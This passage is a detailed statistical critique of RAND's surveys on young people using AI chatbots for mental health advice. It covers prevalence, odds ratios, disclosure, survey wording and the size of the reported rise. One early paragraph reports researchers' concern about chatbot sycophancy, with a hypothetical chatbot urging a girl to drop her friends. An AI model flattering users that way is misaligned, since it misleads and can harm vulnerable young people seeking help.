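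Because the survey asked whether young people had "ever" used a chatbot for mental health advice, it included those who tried one, disliked it and stopped. Asking only current users would have excluded them and made the rating too high. The 8.3% figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of the share of users who found the advice useless, though the sample was small and people may forget unhelpful conversations sooner than helpful ones.

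McBain and colleagues warn that the ratings may reflect chatbots' "tendencies toward sycophancy and overflattery" instead of the quality of the advice. A sycophantic chatbot agrees with users and praises them even when they are wrong. Suppose a girl writes that her friends left her out of a party, and the chatbot replies that she deserves better and should drop them. She feels understood and rates the advice as helpful, but a month after following it she may have no friends. Yu told Powell that most AI models try to be appealing and flattering to keep their customers, and that whether the advice is helpful and accurate is still an open question.

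The survey doesn't test this explanation. It's plausible, but the lukewarm ratings don't fit it very well, since one might expect flattered users to say "very helpful" more than a quarter of the time. The answer scale could account for much of the 91.7% on its own. Separating the two would require clinicians to rate real conversations without knowing how the users had rated them, or a study that followed users to see whether they got better. The 91.7% is evidence that young people are mostly satisfied, which helps explain why they might come back, but it is very weak evidence that the advice is good.

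Among users, 63.3% told no one about their chatbot use, 28.0% told a friend and 16.4% told an adult. These figures add up to 107.7%, so at least 7.7% of users told both a friend and an adult. The overlap could be larger if the survey listed other people to choose from, such as a brother or sister.

The 28.0% who told a friend and the 16.4% who told a trusted adult are almost certainly shares of all users, as KPRC Click2Houston reports them. Among the 36.7% who told anyone, about 76% told a friend and 45% told a trusted adult. AJMC introduces the 28.0% and 16.4% with the words "among those who did disclose", which makes them sound like shares of the 36.7%. If they were, more than half of the people who told someone would have told neither a friend nor a trusted adult, which is hard to believe.

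Among users, 83.6% had not told a trusted adult, such as a parent, teacher or physician, that they used chatbots for mental health advice. McBain and colleagues are concerned because a clinician who doesn't know about the chatbot can't correct bad advice from it. They also think the privacy may help young people who are too ashamed to talk to adults or friends. The category of trusted adult is less clear for respondents aged 18 to 21, whose friends may also be adults.

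Young people who didn't tell anyone were not necessarily keeping a secret. A student who asked one question about exam nerves may never have had a reason to mention it. The published results don't show whether people who asked every day were more or less open than those who asked once, which would be useful to know. There is also no comparison figure, such as how many young people tell someone when they look up "panic attack" on a search engine.

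A user who told no one about the chatbot may still have told someone about the problem. A boy could talk to his mother about being bullied without mentioning that he had also asked ChatGPT. McBain called the share of young people using chatbots for mental health advice "a sad number", according to Advisory Board, because one would hope they had supportive relationships to turn to. Some users surely lack them, but the outcomes listed in the paper's abstract don't include support from family or friends, so the survey doesn't show how many.

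### The comparison with professional counseling

In its press release, RAND also compares the 19.2% with "the 19.8% who reported receiving counseling from a mental health professional". The wording suggests that both figures come from the same respondents, which is unlikely because the abstract mentions only one question about care, on speaking with a physician in the previous six months. RAND gives no source, age range or period for the 19.8%. KPRC Click2Houston says the figure refers to "adolescents", which suggests a younger group than 12 to 21. It also says the researchers emphasized that the two measures are not directly comparable, but doesn't give their reason.

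The most likely source of the 19.8% figure is the Teen National Health Interview Survey. KFF reports that 20% of the 12- to 17-year-olds in that survey said they had received mental health therapy or counseling in the past year, which matches 19.8% after rounding. The adolescents answered for themselves, which fits RAND's phrase "reported receiving".

Two other federal figures match the 19.8% less well. The US Health Resources and Services Administration found that parents and caregivers thought 20.9% of adolescents had needed treatment or counseling from a mental health professional in 2023, and that 82.6% of those had received it, which works out to 17.3% of all adolescents. *Mental Health Treatment Among Children Aged 5–17 Years* (Zablotsky and Ng, 2023) reports that 18.9% of those aged 12 to 17 had received treatment in the 12 months before a 2021 survey, but this includes young people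 who only took medication. Another year's figures from one of these surveys might also come to 19.8%, so linking that figure to the teen survey is an inference.

If it's correct, the two percentages differ in almost every way. The counseling figure covers 12- to 17-year-olds and counseling received within a single year, three or four years before the RAND survey, during the pandemic and its aftermath. The chatbot figure covers 12- to 21-year-olds and any use up to November 2025. Counseling also requires an appointment with a professional, while a single typed question counts as chatbot use.

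The differences in age and time window both make chatbot use look more common relative to counseling than it would in a like-for-like comparison. Asking only about the past year could only lower the 19.2%. Leaving out the 18- to 21-year-olds would also lower it, possibly by a lot, because they reported more use than younger respondents. In early 2025, by the calculation in the previous section, about 7.8% of respondents under 18 had asked a chatbot for advice, compared with 13.1% overall. If the ratio between those rates was the same in November, about 11% of respondents under 18 had ever asked a chatbot, compared with 20% who had seen a counselor or therapist within one year.

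The survey doesn't show that chatbots match counselors, even in the number of young people they reach. The counseling figure probably comes from a different group of adolescents, so it can't show how many chatbot users were also seeing a professional.

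## Differences by sex, age, contact with a physician and race

In the November 2025 survey, the odds of having asked a chatbot for mental health advice were almost twice as high for girls and young women as for boys and young men, and about three times as high for people aged 18 to 21 as for those aged 12 to 14. The odds were also higher for young people who had recently spoken with a physician about their mental health. McBain and colleagues report these differences as adjusted odds ratios, which some news reports misread as ratios of probabilities.

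The table shows both. The higher percentage in each row comes from *1 in 5 youths, young adults seek mental health advice from AI*, a summary of the paper in the trade publication Becker's Behavioral Health. The lower percentage and the last column are approximate calculations, explained below.

| Comparison | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) | Had used a chatbot for advice | Times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
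| Females and males | 2.10 (1.36–3.23) | 25% and 13% | 1.9 |
| Ages 18–21 and 12–14 | 3.65 (1.98–6.74) | 24.1% and 8% | 3.0 |
| Spoke with a physician in the past six months and did not | 1.89 (1.18–3.03) | 27.7% and 17% | 1.6 |

### What the regression compares

The odds ratios come from a multivariable logistic regression. The model starts with the odds of a yes for a reference person, such as a 13-year-old boy who hasn't spoken with a physician about his mental health. It then multiplies those odds by a factor for each way in which somebody else differs from him:

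odds = baseline odds × 2.10 (if female) × 3.65 (if aged 18 to 21) × 1.89 (if spoke with a physician) × factors for other characteristics

The odds ratios are adjusted because the model estimates all the factors together. Researchers like this kind of model for yes-or-no answers because its predicted probabilities always stay between 0% and 100%.

Suppose 5% of boys like the 13-year-old have used a chatbot for advice, which is odds of 0.053. For a 20-year-old woman who has spoken with a physician and is otherwise like him, the model multiplies those odds by 14.5, which gives odds of 0.76, or a probability of 43%, less than nine times his. The calculation assumes that being female raises the odds by the same factor at 13 as at 20, which may not be true.

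The abstract lists six characteristics: age, sex, race and ethnicity, census region, whether the respondent lived in a metropolitan area, and whether they had discussed mental health with a clinician in the past six months. In the early 2025 survey, McBain and colleagues also adjusted for parents' education and marital status, which the 2026 abstract doesn't mention. If the later model left them out, some of the differences between racial groups could reflect differences in parents' education.

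The adjustment seems to have changed the odds ratio for sex very little. Half of the weighted population is male, so if 25% of females had used a chatbot for advice, about 13.3% of males must have done so for the overall figure to be 19.2%. Those two percentages give an unadjusted odds ratio of about 2.2, close to the published 2.10. The odds ratio is consistent with girls being sad or nervous more often, asking for help more readily, or being more willing to admit it in a survey.

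### Why 3.65 is not "nearly 4 times as likely"

Respondents aged 18 to 21 were about three times as likely as those aged 12 to 14 to say they had used a chatbot for advice. AJMC reports "nearly 4 times as likely", which treats the odds ratio of 3.65 as a ratio of probabilities. In the older group, 24.1% said yes, which gives odds of 0.318 (0.241 ÷ 0.759). Dividing by 3.65 gives odds of 0.087 for the younger group, or a probability of 8.0% (0.087 ÷ 1.087).

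A formula does the same in one step, where p is the probability in the comparison group:

ratio of probabilities = odds ratio ÷ (1 − p + p × odds ratio)

With p at 8% and an odds ratio of 3.65, the risk ratio is again 3.0. If p were 1%, the risk ratio would be 3.6, and AJMC's wording would be fine. If p were 30%, it would be only 2.0.

The conversion is approximate when the odds ratio is adjusted. Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues (2011), in *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios*, used this formula to check clinical trials and noted that it tends to exaggerate differences somewhat, so the true figure here may be a little under three. Converting the ends of the published interval gives a range of about 1.8 to 4.6 times as likely. That range is probably too narrow, because intervals converted this way can overstate an estimate's precision (*Overestimation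 of Relative Risk and Prevalence Ratio*).

AJMC's mistake is common and can be much more serious. Knol and colleagues describe a study of how often physicians referred patients with chest pain for a heart procedure. The odds ratio was 0.6 for Black patients compared with White patients, and for women compared with men. A newspaper reported that Black people and women were 40% less likely to get a referral, but the real difference was 7%. Careful wording by researchers may not prevent this, because journalists and other readers naturally take an odds ratio to mean "times more likely", as *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* points out. Knol and colleagues recommend models that estimate the ratio of probabilities directly, such as a version of Poisson regression, which standard statistical software can fit.

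### Where the age difference lies

RAND's press release compares people aged 18 to 21 with "younger teens ages 12 to 17", while the abstract compares them with those aged 12 to 14. The choice makes a big difference. If people aged 18 to 21 made up 37% of the weighted population, as they did in the early 2025 survey, they account for 8.9 of the 19.2 percentage points. The other 10.3 points have to come from the 63% who were under 18, which means that about 16% of them had used a chatbot for advice. The older group was then only about one and a half times as likely as all the under-18s to say yes. (The 16% is well above the 11% that the age pattern of the early survey would imply, so that pattern seems to have changed.)

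The same arithmetic suggests that most of the difference appears by the age of 15. If about 8% of those aged 12 to 14 said yes, about 24% of those aged 15 to 17 must have done so, the same as for young adults. This estimate is rough because it treats the adjusted odds ratio as if it were unadjusted. But even if the rate at ages 12 to 14 was 12%, the rate at 15 to 17 would still be about 20%. A parent who reads in the press release that use is more common after 18 could therefore underestimate how common it is among 16-year-olds.

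McBain and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the age difference, according to *More Youths Report Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health Advice* (2026), a MedPage Today article reposted on the blog Awesome Capital. Mental health conditions are more common among young adults, and older youths have more access to smartphones and less parental supervision. All three could also cause a jump in the middle teens. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026), a review that McBain and Cantor co-wrote, puts the peak age of onset for mental disorders at 14.5.

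The word "ever" in the question probably also contributes to the age difference, because a 20-year-old in the November survey had been old enough to use ChatGPT since it came out, while a 12-year-old was only about 9 at that time.

The difference by age is the best supported, because both surveys found it. In early 2025, the adjusted odds ratio for ages 18 to 21 compared with younger adolescents was 3.99 (1.90 to 8.34). Both surveys could still share an error. For example, younger teenagers may have been less candid because a parent had to approve their participation.

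### What the physician result could mean

Of the young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health (within six months of the survey), 27.7% had also used a chatbot, so nearly three-quarters had not. Becker's Behavioral Health introduces this figure by writing that chatbot use "often coincided with traditional care", but the figure doesn't measure how many chatbot users had spoken with a physician. If 17% of the young people who hadn't spoken with one had used a chatbot, the overall rate of 19.2% implies that about a fifth of all young people had spoken with a physician, and about 30% of chatbot users. The estimate is sensitive to small changes (it rises to 39% if the 17% was really 16%), but probably most chatbot users had not spoken with a physician.

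AJMC suggests, based on this result, that chatbots can work alongside formal care rather than only replace it. This is plausible, since a girl who sees a psychiatrist once a month might ask ChatGPT what to do about a panic attack between appointments. But the survey asked whether people had ever used a chatbot and whether they had spoken with a physician in the past six months. Someone who tried a chatbot once in 2023 and first mentioned her mood to a doctor in October 2025 would count as having done both. Speaking with a physician might also include a few questions at a routine checkup but exclude weekly sessions with a counselor who isn't a physician.

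Greater need could also explain the result, since people who feel worse have more reason to talk to a doctor and more reason to ask a chatbot. The survey didn't measure need, so the regression couldn't compare people with equal need. An invented population of 1,000 young people shows how much this could matter. Of these, 200 are distressed and 800 are not. Whether or not they have seen a doctor, 44% of the distressed group and 13% of the other group use chatbots for advice.

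| | Spoke with a physician | Of these, used a chatbot | Did not speak with one | Of these, used a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed | 100 | 44 | 100 | 44 |
| Not distressed | 112 | 15 | 688 | 89 |
| Everyone | 212 | 59 (27.8%) | 788 | 133 (16.9%) |

The odds ratio for the whole population is 1.90, almost exactly the published figure, even though seeing a doctor has no connection with chatbot use among people who are equally distressed. The overall association arises only because distressed people are more likely both to see a doctor and to use chatbots. If distress had a stronger effect, the published odds ratio could appear even in a population where chatbots kept some distressed teenagers away from doctors.

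Willingness to seek help would have a similar effect. Of two equally unhappy boys, one may tell his doctor, ask a chatbot and report both in a survey, while the other does none of these.

Some young people may also have seen a doctor on a chatbot's advice, or turned to a chatbot after a disappointing appointment.

A cross-sectional survey can't distinguish between these explanations because they all predict that people who have spoken with a physician are more likely to have used a chatbot. Asking about symptoms would help separate need from the other explanations. Researchers would have to survey the same people several times to learn whether they used a chatbot or spoke with a physician first.

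In their review, Nagata and colleagues found only limited evidence of that kind. They cite a study that followed Chinese adolescents and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health later. This favors the explanation based on need, though depending on AI is very different from having once asked it for advice. They conclude that distress and AI use may each increase the other, and that most of the evidence is cross-sectional.

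A survey of students in England gives some evidence that chatbots add to other help. In *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents*, Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues (2026) found that 92.1% of the 662 students who had used AI for mental health support in the past year had also used other forms of support. But 63.2% of those who answered a further question wanted more support than they had, and AI use was concentrated among more vulnerable students. The explanation may be partly that young people use chatbots alongside other help and partly that those who use them have greater need.

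### Monthly use among Black and White users

Among those who had used chatbots for mental health advice, Black respondents were more likely than White respondents to ask for it at least monthly (adjusted odds ratio 5.45, interval 1.44 to 20.66). AJMC reports this as "more than 5 times as likely", which can't be right. Since 42.8% of all users asked at least monthly and White users are probably about half of them, the rate among White users is unlikely to be very low. If it was 35%, five times that would be 175%. An odds ratio of 5.45 would put the rate among Black users at about 75%, or roughly twice as high.

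The article on Awesome Capital reverses the comparison, saying that monthly users were five times more likely to be Black than White. That is almost certainly false, because the survey population was 49.8% White and 13% Black. If equal shares of each group used chatbots at all, at monthly rates of 35% and 75% respectively, White monthly users would still outnumber Black ones by nearly two to one.

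The bigger problem is the small number of Black users in the comparison. If 13% of the 1,009 respondents were Black and they used chatbots at the average rate, there were about 25. There may have been fewer than 20, because only 9.7% of respondents to the early 2025 survey were Black before weighting. If 19 of 25 Black users and 34 of 96 White users asked for advice at least monthly, the unadjusted odds ratio would be 5.8. If three of those 19 had chosen a less frequent option, it would fall to 3.2.

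The published confidence interval is therefore wide. With the White rate at 35%, it allows a rate among Black users anywhere from 44% to 92%. An estimate this imprecise reaches statistical significance only if the estimated odds ratio is above about 3.8. If the true odds ratio were 1.5, a survey like this would usually find no significant difference, and in the rare cases when it found one in that direction, the estimate would be much too large.

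Researchers who make many comparisons will also find some differences by chance. If McBain and colleagues tested use, frequency, helpfulness and disclosure against every characteristic in the model, they made around 44 comparisons, and about two would be significant at the usual 1-in-20 level even if the groups did not differ. A strict correction for 44 comparisons would require a result that would occur by chance less than once in 880 times. Judging by their confidence intervals, the differences by age and sex would meet this standard, but the physician result (about 1 in 120) and the result for Black users (about 1 in 80) would not.

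McBain and colleagues suggest that Black youth may rely more on chatbots because they believe professionals "are not as responsive to their unique needs" or because they have less access to professional services. Both explanations are reasonable, but the survey wasn't designed to test them. According to KPRC Click2Houston, the researchers caution that the sample for this comparison was relatively small and that the result needs more study.

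In the early 2025 survey, Black users were much less likely than White users to call the advice helpful (adjusted odds ratio 0.15, 0.04 to 0.65). McBain and colleagues thought this might point to gaps in chatbots' cultural competency. That survey had 103 Black respondents, so the result probably rests on around a dozen users. It is also hard to reconcile with the later result, since people who find advice unhelpful don't usually come back for it more often. They might if they had nowhere else to go, but chance variation in two small samples could produce much the same pattern.

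### Differences that were not significant

The 2026 abstract reports no difference in overall use by race, region or metropolitan status. Yu told Powell that he wants future research to confirm the lack of a significant difference between rural and metropolitan areas. He also thinks chatbots have particular advantages in rural areas with few mental health professionals, so it would be interesting if young people there really used them no more than others.

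But data that show no significant difference may still be compatible with a large one. Suppose that 140 of the 1,009 respondents lived outside metropolitan areas and that 19.2% of both groups had used a chatbot for advice. With a design effect of 1.8, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 9 percentage points lower in rural areas to 9 points higher. The true rural rate could be about half the metropolitan rate or about one and a half times it. If rural use were 6 points higher, a survey of this size would detect the difference only about one time in four.

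The two surveys also don't establish that the difference between the sexes grew. In early 2025, the only significant difference in use was by age, while in November females were significantly more likely than males to have used a chatbot for advice. But with the early survey's effective sample of about 590, even an odds ratio of 1.6 would have fallen just short of significance, and the gap between 1.6 and November's 2.10 is well within the two surveys' sampling error.

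## How large the rise was and over what period

The estimated share of young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice rose from 13.1% to 19.2%, an increase of 6.1 percentage points, or 47% in relative terms. If the dates in the researchers' own paper are right, this happened over eight or nine months, not a full year. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the surveys, but the true relative rise could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to nearly 100%.

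### One rise, four descriptions

RAND's press release puts the rise at "more than 40%." According to KPRC Click2Houston, the paper's key findings describe it as an increase of nearly half. Both are correct, but "nearly half" is closer. The "6.1% increase" in AJMC is mislabeled.

Powell reports an increase of 60%, which is too high. That figure matches the rounded fractions Hao Yu uses in the same interview, "one in eight" for the early survey and "almost one in five" for the later one. Going from one in eight (12.5%) to one in five (20%) is a 60% increase, but the survey figures are 13.1% and 19.2%, so rounding widens the gap from 6.1 points to 7.5.

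RAND's commentary *Teens Are Turning to Chatbots for Mental Health Help* (2026), written by one of the study's authors and first published by the health news site STAT, also says that use rose from about 1 in 8 to about 1 in 5, which it calls "more than a 40% increase". That is correct for the exact percentages, but the rounded fractions give an increase of 60%.

The number of users rose 52%, from 5.4 million to 8.2 million. Some of that increase comes from the larger population total used for the November survey, so the share of young people who were users is a better basis for comparison. Based on the two surveys, about 13 in 100 young people had asked a chatbot for advice in early 2025, and about 19 in 100 had by November.

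### When the early survey took place

McBain and colleagues surveyed young people "between February and March 2025", according to their 2025 letter. Brown University School of Public Health gives the same months. NBC News also dated the survey to early 2025, according to a summary of its report, *Nearly One In Five Young People Use AI Chatbots*.

But KPRC Click2Houston, AJMC and Psychiatric News Alert's June 2026 report all date the early survey to 2024. Psychiatric News Alert had correctly given February to March 2025 in *More Than One in Eight U.S. Youth Use AI Chatbots* (2025). All three outlets attach the 2024 date to the 13.1% figure, so they must mean the same survey. RAND describes the early survey as "conducted a year earlier", which doesn't match the letter's dates or most of 2024.

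The letter is the best evidence for the dates because the people who ran the survey wrote it and included the dates in their description of the methods. JAMA Network Open doesn't seem to have published a correction. It is unclear why the later accounts differ.

If the letter's dates are correct, the gap between the two survey periods was at least seven months (from the end of March to the start of November) and at most ten (from the start of February to the end of November). Their midpoints are about eight and a half months apart.

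A rise of 6.1 points in eight and a half months is about 0.7 points a month. At that pace, the rise over a full year would have been 8.6 points, or 66%, so "in a single year" makes the growth sound slower than the two estimates suggest. If the early survey had really taken place in November 2024, the pace would have been only 0.5 points a month.

RAND's phrase "over the past year" could also mislead in the other direction, because the press release came out in June 2026 and the survey doesn't cover the six months before that. The earlier result was also reported after a delay. In Brown's press release of November 18, Ateev Mehrotra said it was striking that "already, in late 2025" more than 1 in 10 young people were using chatbots this way, but the answers behind that statement were about eight months old. RAND was collecting the answers that would give 19.2% that same month.

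### How much of the rise could be chance

Psychiatric News Alert calls the rise "significant", but it isn't clear whether this means statistically significant or just large. McBain and colleagues don't compare the two surveys in the abstract of their 2026 paper. The published percentages and sample sizes are enough for a rough statistical test.

The simplest version treats each survey as a simple random sample, with no one in both. The variances of the two percentages are then:

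early 2025: 0.131 × 0.869 ÷ 1,058 = 0.000108

November 2025: 0.192 × 0.808 ÷ 1,009 = 0.000154

Because the two samples are independent, the variance of the difference is the sum of these, or about 0.000261. Its square root is the standard error, 1.6 percentage points. The observed difference of 6.1 points is about 3.8 times the standard error. This ratio is called z, and by convention a difference is significant if z is above 1.96. If use hadn't changed, two surveys like these would differ by 6.1 points or more about once in 6,000 attempts.

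The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.9 to 9.3 points. The interval for the relative rise takes another step, because a ratio can't fall below zero but has no upper limit, so its uncertainty is lopsided. The usual solution is to work with the logarithm of the ratio:

standard error = √(0.869 ÷ (0.131 × 1,058) + 0.808 ÷ (0.192 × 1,009)) = 0.102

The ratio of 19.2 to 13.1 is 1.466, and its natural logarithm is 0.382. The range within 1.96 standard errors of that logarithm is 0.182 to 0.583, which corresponds to ratios of 1.20 to 1.79. The 95% confidence interval for the relative rise is therefore 20% to 79%.

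That calculation understates the uncertainty, because neither survey was a simple random sample. A design effect of 2 makes the standard error about 1.4 times as large. The table shows the calculation for several design effects, assuming the same one for both surveys.

| Design effect | 95% interval, in points | 95% interval, relative rise | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 to 9.3 | 20% to 79% | 3.8 |
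| 2 | 1.6 to 10.6 | 10% to 95% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 11.6 | 4% to 107% | 2.2 |
| 3.7 | 0.0 to 12.2 | 0% to 115% | 2.0 |

The row for a design effect of 2 is probably the most realistic. A chart in the 2025 letter by McBain and colleagues shows 112 users in the early survey: 27 aged 12 to 14, 53 aged 15 to 17 and 32 aged 18 to 21. These counts support the earlier estimate of about 1.8 for that survey's design effect, which was also the rough figure for November. Other corrections probably pushed the early survey's design effect higher. For example, weighting raised the share of respondents whose parents had never married from 21.6% to 37.4%, though some of that change reflects the larger weights for older respondents.

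The rise would be statistically significant unless the design effect were about 3.7 or higher in both surveys, which would be surprisingly high. If RAND's November sample was as heavily concentrated in four states as its 2024 recruitment letters, and the researchers corrected for this, the design effect could be about 2.6. Even with a design effect of 2.6 in both surveys, the rise would still be significant (z = 2.3).

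So the populations that the two surveys represent probably did differ, but the size of the difference is much less certain. RAND's "more than 40%" fairly describes the best estimate, but the true rise could be smaller. If we assume a design effect of 2 and use only these two surveys, there is about a 60% chance that the true rise was above 40%. The data are compatible with a rise of 15%, and also with the Harvard Gazette's 60%, even though that number came from rounding.

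These intervals also assume that the surveys differed only in who happened to be sampled. If about 1.7 of the 6.1 points came from changes in the wording or the panel, the remaining 4.4 points would not be statistically significant at a design effect of 2.

### People who may have answered twice

The calculation assumes the two surveys had separate groups of respondents, but some people may have taken both, because both drew on the American Youth Panel. RAND built the panel partly to question the same people repeatedly, and its page *American Youth Panel* describes tracking how young people's attitudes and behavior change as they grow up.

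Around 300 people could have answered both surveys. If RAND contacted all 1,138 people in the panel that spring and half responded, about 570 would have answered the first survey. At November's rates of invitation and completion, about 290 of them would have answered again. The overlap would be larger if people who answer one survey are more likely to answer the next, and smaller if RAND contacted only part of the panel in spring.

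When some of the same people answer two surveys, the estimated difference between the surveys is usually more precise. If the early sample happened to include unusually many teenagers who like confiding in chatbots, and the same teenagers answered in November, they would raise both percentages and have little effect on the difference. The gain here would be small. If 300 people answered both surveys, the correlation between their answers was 0.5 and the design effect was 2, z would rise from 2.7 to 2.9.

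It would be more useful to compare the two answers each of those 300 people gave. Because the question was whether they had ever used a chatbot for advice, a change from yes to no would mean that they had made a mistake, read the question differently or been reluctant to admit it. A change from no to yes would be direct evidence of new use, unaffected by the switch from two panels to one. The abstract of the 2026 paper doesn't mention such a comparison.

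### Whether young people were starting faster

Yu called the change "a rapid increase in one year", and Powell reports that the survey's organizers expect the trend to continue. It almost has to for a while, because the November question covered any past use, and the earlier one apparently did too, so people who tried it once and stopped still count until they turn 22.

A steady flow of new users would have produced a large rise even if growth had not sped up. ChatGPT came out about 27 months before the earlier survey. If the share of young people who had asked a chatbot for advice grew evenly from zero over that time, it grew by about 0.49 points a month. At that pace, it would have reached 17.2% after another eight and a half months. That accounts for about two-thirds of the reported rise, and the remaining 2 points are well within sampling error (about 5 points either way, with a design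 effect of 2).

Growth surely wasn't that even. It was probably slower in the first months, when few teenagers had heard of ChatGPT, so the pace just before the early survey would have been above average. That would put the expected figure for November even closer to 19.2%, or above it. The two surveys are good evidence that more young people had tried this by November, but they don't show that young people were taking it up faster than before.

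For the overall share to rise by 6.1 points, more than 7% of the age group, or about 3 million people, would still have had to try a chatbot for advice for the first time. This is more than 6.1% because, over the eight and a half months, about 7% of the age group turned 22 and left, and a similar number of children turned 12 and joined. Those who left were more likely than average to have used a chatbot for advice, and those who joined were less likely.

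### Which ages account for the rise

Comparing the surveys by age gives less uniform results. For respondents under 18, the early 2025 figures come from the unweighted counts in the 2025 letter, and the November figures are the rough estimates worked out earlier from the published odds ratio.

| Age | Early 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 12–14 | 6% | about 8% |
| 15–17 | 11% | about 24% |
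| 18–21 | 22.2% | 24.1% |

People aged 18 to 21 are about 37% of the population, so their 1.9-point increase accounts for only 0.7 points of the overall rise. The other 5.4 points must come from adolescents under 18, mostly 15- to 17-year-olds. Even the more cautious November estimate for ages 15 to 17, about 20%, is nearly double the early figure.

The small increase among young adults is very uncertain because neither survey included many of them. Their true rate could have changed by anything from a fall of about 8 percentage points to a rise of about 12. The early survey was much more precise for adolescents, with more than 900 respondents, so the doubling at ages 15 to 17 is harder to attribute to chance in that sample.

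The rise among 15- to 17-year-olds could be real, since high school students may have caught up with people a few years older. But a doubling in less than nine months, with almost no change among young adults, might also occur if the 15- to 17-year-olds in the November panel differed from those in the two panels RAND used in spring.

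## Whether the two surveys measured the same thing

The surveys used different panels, and by November RAND had also changed the name of the technology, the examples and the list of feelings. RAND fairly calls the earlier survey "similar" in its press release, but small changes in a question can move an estimate by a few points. If the new wording accounted for 1.7 points of the rise, the rest would not be statistically significant. That would happen if about 9% of the November users, or roughly 17 people in the sample, would have said no to the earlier question.

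| | Early 2025 | November 2025 | Likely effect on the November figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | "Generative AI", with a definition | "AI chatbots" | Slightly higher |
| Examples | ChatGPT, Gemini, My AI | The same three, plus Character.AI and Meta AI | Higher |
| Feelings | Sad, angry or nervous | Sad, angry, nervous or stressed | Higher |
| Opening question | Whether they had ever used generative AI | None reported | Higher, if anything |
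| Panels | RAND's and Ipsos's | RAND's only | Unclear |

### What the new wording could add

Generative AI is a broad term for software that produces text, images or other material. A 12-year-old who chats with My AI every day may not realize that it counts. McBain and colleagues gave respondents a definition, which must have helped, but "AI chatbot" needs less explaining. The older term also covers a few things that "AI chatbot" leaves out, such as the AI-written answers above search results, so the change in wording could have lost some users as well as gained some. The net effect is probably small because both surveys named ChatGPT, the chatbot most young people use.

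The two new examples, Character.AI and Meta AI, could matter more. *The Effects of Providing Examples in Survey Questions* reports experiments on questions about food in which unusual examples changed people's answers more than typical ones, probably because people think of the typical ones anyway. Examples also reminded respondents of items they had forgotten or weren't sure they should include. Similarly, *Using examples to increase recall in self-administered questionnaires*, which reports a field experiment with 2,137 adults on Medicaid, the US health program for people with low incomes, found that examples seem to improve recall of less obvious kinds of events but may reduce recall of obvious ones.

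A service for talking to invented characters is an unusual chatbot compared with ChatGPT, so someone who had confided in a character might not have thought of the service as generative AI until she saw its name on a list.

Data on which chatbots teenagers use give a rough limit on this effect. Pew Research Center (2025) asked 894 teenage chatbot users in September and October 2025 which ones they used, and 92% used ChatGPT, 31% Meta AI and 14% Character.AI. Among all teenagers, 59% used ChatGPT, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*, and 64% used any chatbot, according to AJMC. So about 5% of teenagers used chatbots but not ChatGPT. If 30% of that group had asked for advice, and all of them would have said no without the extra examples, the examples would have added 1.5 points to the November figure.

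This isn't a strict ceiling, since a boy might use ChatGPT for chemistry and Character.AI when he is sad. About 9% of all teenagers used Character.AI. If a quarter of them had asked for advice only on Character.AI, and half of that group would have overlooked this use when answering the early survey, that would add another 1.1 percentage points. The real effect is probably smaller than the two figures combined, because many of these users would have said yes anyway.

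Adding "stressed" can only broaden the question. Anyone who had asked for help when sad, angry or nervous should still say yes, and anyone who had asked only when stressed should now say yes too. If this change explained the whole rise, almost a third of the November users would have asked for help only when stressed. That seems too many, because a teenager who is stressed about an exam is usually nervous about it too.

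Respondents don't parse a list of feelings closely. Many students would call themselves "stressed" in a week with three deadlines, but one who had asked ChatGPT to help her plan that week might not have recognized herself in "sad, angry, or nervous". An effect of 1 or 2 points from this difference in wording would be unsurprising, although neither survey can be used to measure it.

The earlier questionnaire may also have asked about past use differently. As McBain and colleagues describe it, the opening question asked whether respondents had "ever" used generative AI, and the next asked whether they "had sought" advice or help. Most people would take the second question to include the past, but some who had sought advice once and stopped may have said no. In AJMC's description of the November survey, the question about advice itself includes "ever". If the questionnaires did differ in this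 way, the later one would have counted more former users.

The opening question could itself have affected the answers about advice. A teenager who used My AI but said she had never used generative AI might have skipped the question about advice, or answered no to be consistent. The early survey's chart includes 1,055 of the 1,058 respondents, so the researchers either asked nearly everyone about advice or recorded a no for those who said they had never used generative AI.

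Wording effects of this size occur in surveys about AI. When the US Census Bureau changed its question to businesses about AI in November 2025, the measured rate of use went from about 10% to 17%, as the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) describes. The old question had covered only AI used to produce goods and services. Broadening that is a much bigger change than adding one feeling to a list of three, so any effect in the RAND surveys should be smaller. Still, the Census figure rose by more than the 6.1 points at issue here, and a reader who knew only the two percentages might have mistaken the rise for rapid growth in AI use.

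### What the change of panels could do

Unlike the wording, the change in panels could have raised or lowered the estimate. Suppose half of the early sample came from RAND's panel and half from Ipsos's, and that 16% of RAND's members and 10% of Ipsos's had asked a chatbot for advice. The combined estimate would be 13%. Dropping Ipsos's panel would raise it to 16% even if no more young people had asked a chatbot for advice. If Ipsos's members were instead more likely to have asked, dropping them would hide part of a real increase.

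RAND's young panelists get many questions about AI, which may have increased the chatbot use they reported. In May 2025, between the two chatbot surveys, RAND surveyed the same panel about AI and schoolwork. People who repeatedly answer questions on a subject sometimes change their behavior or become better at noticing it, which survey researchers call panel conditioning. Any such effect is probably slight here, because a question about using AI for homework is unlikely to lead many teenagers to ask ChatGPT for mental health advice.

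RAND could check for a difference between the panels by using data it already has to compare the two groups of respondents to the early survey. The check would be crude because, with about 530 people from each panel and a design effect of 1.8, the difference would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points. It could reveal a large gap but might miss one that added 2 points to the rise. Comparing only RAND panel members in both surveys would remove Ipsos from the comparison but discard about half the early sample. The later respondents would still include many new recruits, because the panel had grown.

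### More occasional users, but no more regular ones

The frequency of use changed more than the headline figure did. In early 2025, 65.5% of users said they sought advice at least monthly. In November, 42.8% did. Multiplying each percentage by the share of young people who were users gives a surprising result:

| Asked a chatbot for mental health advice | Early 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
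| At least monthly | 8.6% of everyone | 8.2% of everyone |
| Less often | 4.5% | 11.0% |
| All users | 13.1% | 19.2% |

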